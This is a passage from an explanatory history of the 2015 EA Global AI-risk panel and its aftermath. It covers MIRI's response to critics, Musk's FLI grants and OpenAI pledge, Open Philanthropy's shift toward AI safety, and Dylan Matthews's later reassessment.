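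On 28 August, MIRI repeated that it rejected Pascal's mugging, and said its own researchers had coined the term. It quoted Yudkowsky, who had written in 2013 that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, some other project should have a larger chance of an equally huge effect. He accepted that one more dollar would always make a tiny difference to a very large problem, but thought this became Pascal's wager only if the *whole* effort had a tiny chance of success. MIRI compared its work to putting part of each pay cheque into a child's college fund. Saving is sensible even though any single payment is unlikely to decide the child's career.

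People at the conference relied on the argument that Matthews attacked, but MIRI did not. A commenter who had also attended confirmed hearing it there and noted that Matthews had attributed it to attendees, not to MIRI. Carey conceded that if the argument annoyed even people at EA Global, the people using it should probably stop.

### What did Bostrom mean by "low"?

The confusion arose partly because Bostrom said on the panel that people had a "low" probability of making a difference, rather than a "medium" or "high" one. Matthews and a number of others apparently took this to mean that AI was a speculative cause. Since the attendees were using Bostrom's numbers, his remark must have sounded like confirmation that the whole case depended on a small chance of success.

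The writer of MIRI's post asked Bostrom what he had meant. Bostrom said he had meant that any one person in the audience was very unlikely to save the world from an AI catastrophe, not that a catastrophe was improbable. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

An invented example shows how much these probabilities can differ. Suppose there is a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, and 1,000 people working on safety reduce it to 9.9%. The probability of a catastrophe is still about one in ten, and the probability that the group prevents one is one in a thousand. Divided equally, each person's share of that is one in a million, which most people would call low. Yet if the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly seven billion people alive in 2015, each person's work would save 7,000 lives in expectation, without counting future people.

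Carey had quoted a similar comparison by Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference. Wiblin estimated that a volunteer had between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging a US presidential election, and said he had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning because the probability was low and the payoff high.

Bostrom's explanation fits the word he used, and there is no good reason to doubt it. But the comparison with an election is imperfect. Campaign volunteers know that enough votes will elect their candidate, and they can estimate from past results how much their work matters. Nobody in 2015 knew whether *any* amount of safety research would be enough. If the 1,000 people in the example cut the risk by only one part in a million, each person's effect would be one in ten billion, and the expected benefit would fall to less than one life. Bostrom had said that the risk was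 not tiny and that each person's effect was, but he had not said how much everyone could achieve together. Matthews could have accepted the explanation and still doubted that donations to AI safety would do any good.

### Press access and the menu

The 2015 conference was on the record for journalists. Matthews, who has since decided that he was wrong to dismiss AI, wrote in 2026 that the organisers changed this for all later conferences because of what he had done. Later documents confirm the rule but not the reason. EA Global (2022) told attendees of its 2022 San Francisco conference that, by default, journalists would not quote talks or informal conversations, although they could ask for interviews. Under that rule, Matthews would have needed permission to quote the people who called poverty a rounding error.

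The organisers still admitted critics under the new rule. *Some post-EAG thoughts on journalists* (2023) discusses the admission of a journalist who had sometimes written critically about effective altruism. Its writer, an effective altruist, worried about attendees' privacy but would have been "deeply concerned" if the organisers had ever excluded Matthews for his article.

The organisers also faced a quarrel about food. According to Kaufman's *Meat at EA Global* (2015), they had promised animal activists an all-vegan conference, then announced a few days before it began that they would serve some meat in a separate area. Kaufman considered this a good compromise. Another attendee at first agreed, but concluded in *Food Choices at EA Global* (2015) that some people insisted on meat mainly because giving it up for moral reasons would mean admitting that eating it was wrong.

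In *Elon Got Me Banned From Effective Altruism. Now I'm Back* (2025), the animal activist Wayne Hsiung wrote that insiders had told him the conference served meat at Musk's request, and that the organisers refused him entry after he publicly suggested a protest. His claim about Musk is second-hand, and Kaufman, writing the week after the conference, gave no reason for the menu change. By 2022, all the food at EA Global in San Francisco was vegan.

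## What did Musk's money and the panel change for AI safety?

On 1 July 2015, a month before the panel, FLI announced how it would spend the first part of Musk's January gift. Grants went to Bostrom, to Russell and to Soares's institute, and Dewey had helped run the competition. So by the time of the panel, Musk was already funding the work of the other three speakers.

### The January gift and the July grants

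Musk had announced the $10 million on 15 January, shortly after the Puerto Rico conference. He did so because research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind, had signed the open letter on AI, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and had Musk as an adviser, said most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

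About 300 researchers applied, and they asked for $105 million between them. FLI chose 37 projects. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million, but the grants listed in it add up to about $6.7 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The panellists and their institutes received the following:

| Recipient | Project | Amount |
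|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Oxford | A strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 |
| Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment and moral reasoning | $342,727 |
| MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| MIRI | AI Impacts, a project on when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do | $49,310 |

These four grants come to $2.1 million, nearly a third of the total. That was a lot of money for such a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, so Musk's whole gift could have paid for both institutes for five years. MIRI's two grants would have covered three to four months of its spending. FHI had to share Bostrom's grant with the Cambridge centre. Even so, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that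 the money would make FHI the world's largest institute for research on how to respond to smarter-than-human AI.

Musk paid for only part of the round. He had capped his share at $6 million, spread evenly over three years, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why this schedule made shorter projects hard to fund. If FLI had spent half of the first year's $2 million on three-year projects and half on one-year projects, $1 million would have been left over in each of the next two years, because the one-year projects would have needed no more money. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which let FLI fund shorter projects too, and persuaded some applicants to spread their work over a longer period. Its staff thought FLI would very probably have rejected the extra projects without this money, though some of those projects might have found another funder.

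Open Philanthropy also disclosed its staff's ties to the people involved. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, an analyst who took part in the decision. Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before him, had become a GiveWell analyst too. These connections show that in 2015 the funders, the reviewers and the established institutes belonged to much the same circle, but they don't show that anyone won a grant unfairly.

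Most of the money went outside the panellists' institutes, largely to university researchers. Manuela Veloso, who had debated Russell and Soares in June, received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of two leading associations of AI researchers, also won grants. Several projects had little to do with superintelligence, such as one on AI's economic effects and another on human control of weapons. Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first to explicitly fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, which may have been more important than the sums. Computer scientists could now get grants to study AI safety, much as they could for other parts of their field.

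FLI told finalists in the round that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants withdrew, possibly because so small a grant wasn't worth the paperwork. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. That weakness looks larger in hindsight because deep learning became the method behind the most capable AI systems.

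### After the panel

No known source records a new commitment by Musk at EA Global. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), published two weeks after the panel, led with the July grants, and the annual report lists only the January gift from Musk. He could have promised money to someone else, but the reporters in the room would probably have covered a public pledge.

MIRI doubled its core research team that year and called its fundraiser the most successful it had ever held. Sharing a stage with Musk probably helped, but Bostrom's book, the open letter and the July grants had also drawn attention to the institute, so it is impossible to tell how many donors gave because of the panel.

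Musk made his next large commitment four months later, on 11 December, when he and the investor Sam Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new organisation meant to develop AI for the good of humanity. According to the launch statement, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and several others had together committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

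It is unclear how much of the $1 billion Musk had promised. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) says he paid $38 million, less than 4% of the joint pledge but almost four times his gift to FLI. Musk later sued OpenAI for turning itself into a business. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 a jury found he had sued too late, the judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

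Musk's gift to FLI funded grants to people who studied how to keep AI safe or how to prepare society for it. His other gift went to OpenAI, which set out to build advanced AI.

### Did the panel bring AI safety into effective altruism?

Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's most important grantmaker, had begun turning to AI long before the panel. It started a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. That June, Karnofsky guessed that so few people were working on the problem because they had overlooked it, not because they had good reason to think it could wait. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority cause, and around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It is still easy to date the movement's turn to AI from the panel, because Matthews's article made the panel famous.

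GiveWell's report on AI risk appeared in August 2015, the same month as the panel, but it drew on this earlier work. It covered a broader range of dangers than the panellists did, including both the risk of losing control of a machine with the wrong goal and the risk that governments might use AI for surveillance, social control or war. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that AI's effects on military strategy, including nuclear deterrence, might be among the most serious and least studied risks. MIRI and FHI had not concentrated on these, so Open Philanthropy had not simply adopted the panellists' case.

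Part of the report's reasoning is open to question, because the January letter could hardly have counted against the risk of losing control of AI, whatever its signatories believed. GiveWell was unsure whether the AI researchers who signed it really thought the problem was worth studying. If they did, GiveWell saw their support as a reason to take the risk seriously, but it was also concerned by the possibility that they had signed without much thought, since the people best placed to examine the problem would then be failing to do so. A good counterargument could have counted against the risk, and GiveWell had looked for one among senior computer scientists and in the published criticism of Bostrom's book, but found the arguments there largely unconvincing.

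In an account that Open Philanthropy published in 2016, Karnofsky attributed his change of mind mainly to the reception of *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference. He also mentioned smaller causes. MIRI had become better organised. He had once expected that people would be able to see why a system did what it did, but deep learning seemed to make this very hard. He had also come to respect the effective altruists he knew, and had become more willing to support projects that might not show results for years.

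Karnofsky did not list EA Global among the causes, although he spoke there. This is fairly good evidence that the panel made little difference to him, because he considered even minor influences, such as his housemates' opinions.

Karnofsky looked for neglected causes, and he worried that Musk's gift and the open letter had attracted so much attention to AI risk that it was no longer neglected. But Open Philanthropy studied the applications to FLI, found more good ones than Musk's money would cover, and paid for some of the rest. It then hired Dewey to survey the field. During the same year Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform society, and in 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists.

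FLI, which had a stake in the matter, also traced the year's progress to its own conference, open letters and grants.

But neither account covers ordinary members of the movement. Karnofsky had been arguing about AI for eight years and probably had less to learn from an hour's discussion than almost anyone else at the conference. A student who knew effective altruism for funding mosquito nets might have first heard of alignment that weekend. Judging by the 2014 survey, though, many members were already interested.

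The largest changes came later. Open Philanthropy helped Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The center's possible research topics included inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had recommended in 2015. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $500,000, about half the institute's annual budget at the time of the panel. It made the grant despite "strong reservations" about the research, after a review of five of MIRI's best papers and results from 2015 and 2016.

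In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, moved further towards AI. One disappointed effective altruist complained in *Here are my rules of thumb for improving communication* that 80,000 Hours and Will MacAskill, a philosopher and founder of the movement, now worked almost exclusively on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They had liked the movement best between about 2015 and 2018. By this account, AI came to dominate the movement years after the panel, whereas Matthews thought it had done so by the summer of 2015. Both could be right, because people who travel to a conference at Google may have different interests from those who attend a local group.

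### Matthews changes his mind

Matthews (2026) wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot*, an EA Forum post of 15 April, that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong about AI in 2015. He no longer writes as an outsider, since he has left journalism and works for Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy.

Matthews recalled three people he had met at the conference. Chris Olah was "a guy doing AI stuff at Google", Amanda Askell was writing a doctoral thesis in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He also did more than almost anyone to found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Askell became responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which does technical work on AI safety.

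All three had bet their careers on AI, which Matthews thought at the time was a bad bet. He did not say that the panel influenced any of them. Olah already worked on AI, and Askell and Shlegeris didn't move to AI safety full-time until later. Matthews also chose three people who had become successful. Others at the conference may have made the same bet and achieved little, and a fair test of the bet would have to include them.

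He thought he had put too much trust in established institutions. He had reasoned that if AI was going to be so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Karnofsky had made almost the same mistake in 2012.

Matthews was slightly unfair to the computer scientists. He wrote that none of this was happening in 2015, but the open letter from January of that year had more than 8,600 signatures by December, including those of leading AI researchers. The letter's wording was too broad to count as a warning, though.

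Matthews also admitted to a prejudice against anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that outsmarted people required too many leaps of imagination. He had some reason for this attitude. OpenAI and the transformer, the network design behind later language models, did not exist yet, so the case for powerful AI had to rely on abstract argument and extrapolation. He still thinks such reasoning often goes wrong, and cited the poor record of the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists.

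Matthews has changed his mind most about whom to trust. Two forecasters from the movement, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, and their main error was to expect too little revenue for AI companies. In 2015 Matthews would have dismissed a prediction that the economy would grow by 30% a year. He is still extremely sceptical of it, but he would now listen to the argument. He compared this to how people treated the historian Edward Keenan, who held that the Bolshevik Revolution mattered less than the collectivisation of farms that began in 1928. Other historians could call the idea crazy, but none would have called Keenan a fool.

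Matthews also thinks the people he met did "incredibly impactful work", which is a stronger claim than saying they foresaw how important AI would be. Most of the dispute under his post was about the stronger claim.

### Did early AI safety work help?

One commenter agreed that the AI safety community had been right about the pace of AI, but doubted that its work had made AI any safer. Companies had their own reasons to study how their models worked, because customers don't want to buy a machine that nobody understands. Films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had already made dangerous AI familiar to the public. The commenter suspected that effective altruism would have done more good if it had kept to mosquito nets and farm animals, partly because AI had put some people off the movement.

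Someone replied with a comparison of how often researchers cited each AI company's recent work on interpretability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were cited more than OpenAI, and OpenAI far more than the others. All of these companies want to sell reliable products, so that motive can't fully explain the difference. It might reflect the influence of people who worried about AI early on, the companies' sizes, or how freely they publish.

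Another commenter credited effective altruists with better staffing at government AI safety institutes, with independent groups that test AI models, such as METR, and with programmes that train new researchers. Market pressure is less likely to explain these, because a company gains little from inspectors it doesn't control. The commenter argued that even if some of this work would have happened anyway, it was better to have it sooner. These efforts are all meant to reduce the risk, but nobody in the discussion could show how much they had reduced it.

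The commenters also disagreed about the mosquito nets. One pointed out that nets are worth much less if AI is about to kill everyone. A net lasts only about three years, but the usual estimates of its value assume the child who sleeps under it will live a full life and earn more for 40 years. Another commenter noted that Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge was worth about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation then, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had paid out in its history. If even a tenth of that money goes to global health, the early interest in AI could pay for far more nets than it displaced, provided the founders keep their pledge and the shares hold their value.

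AI safety advocates may also have made the danger worse. One commenter suggested that they caused the race between AI companies to start earlier and made it more intense, by getting future industry leaders obsessed with the subject and helping OpenAI get started. The commenter had not looked into the history and called this only plausible.

*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj's reply to Matthews on Substack, fills in some of that history. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. They meant it as an alignment technique, but it also made useful assistants, and so products, out of language models that had merely continued a text. Effective altruists were also among the first to find that language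 models improve predictably as they grow, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for a far larger model while many colleagues doubted it would work, and he later left to found Anthropic.

Christiano received one of FLI's 2015 grants, $50,000 for a project on human oversight of AI, and Amodei helped Open Philanthropy assess the first round of applications. The small group that worked on safety in 2015 therefore included people who later made AI much more capable.

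Henryaj compared them unfavourably with Leo Szilárd, the physicist in Russell's example, who at first kept his idea of a nuclear chain reaction from other scientists and urged colleagues not to spread it. He changed course only when he thought Germany was building a bomb. Henryaj did not think it obvious that anyone else had been about to spend millions on training language models, but conceded that it might have happened anyway. Google already owned DeepMind and had good commercial reasons to improve how well its software handled language, so a long delay seems unlikely. But even two or three more years might have helped researchers who were only beginning to work on alignment.

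Musk gave OpenAI, which built advanced AI, nearly four times as much as he gave for FLI's grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. If OpenAI did bring forward the race to build advanced AI, his money for it may well have raised the risk more than the FLI grants lowered it.

If safety advocates had enough influence to speed up the whole industry, they probably also had some influence over how carefully it worked, though the two may not have been equal. The commenter who raised the possibility of a faster race did not think it counted against future AI safety work. If the race has already begun, giving up that work would not stop it.
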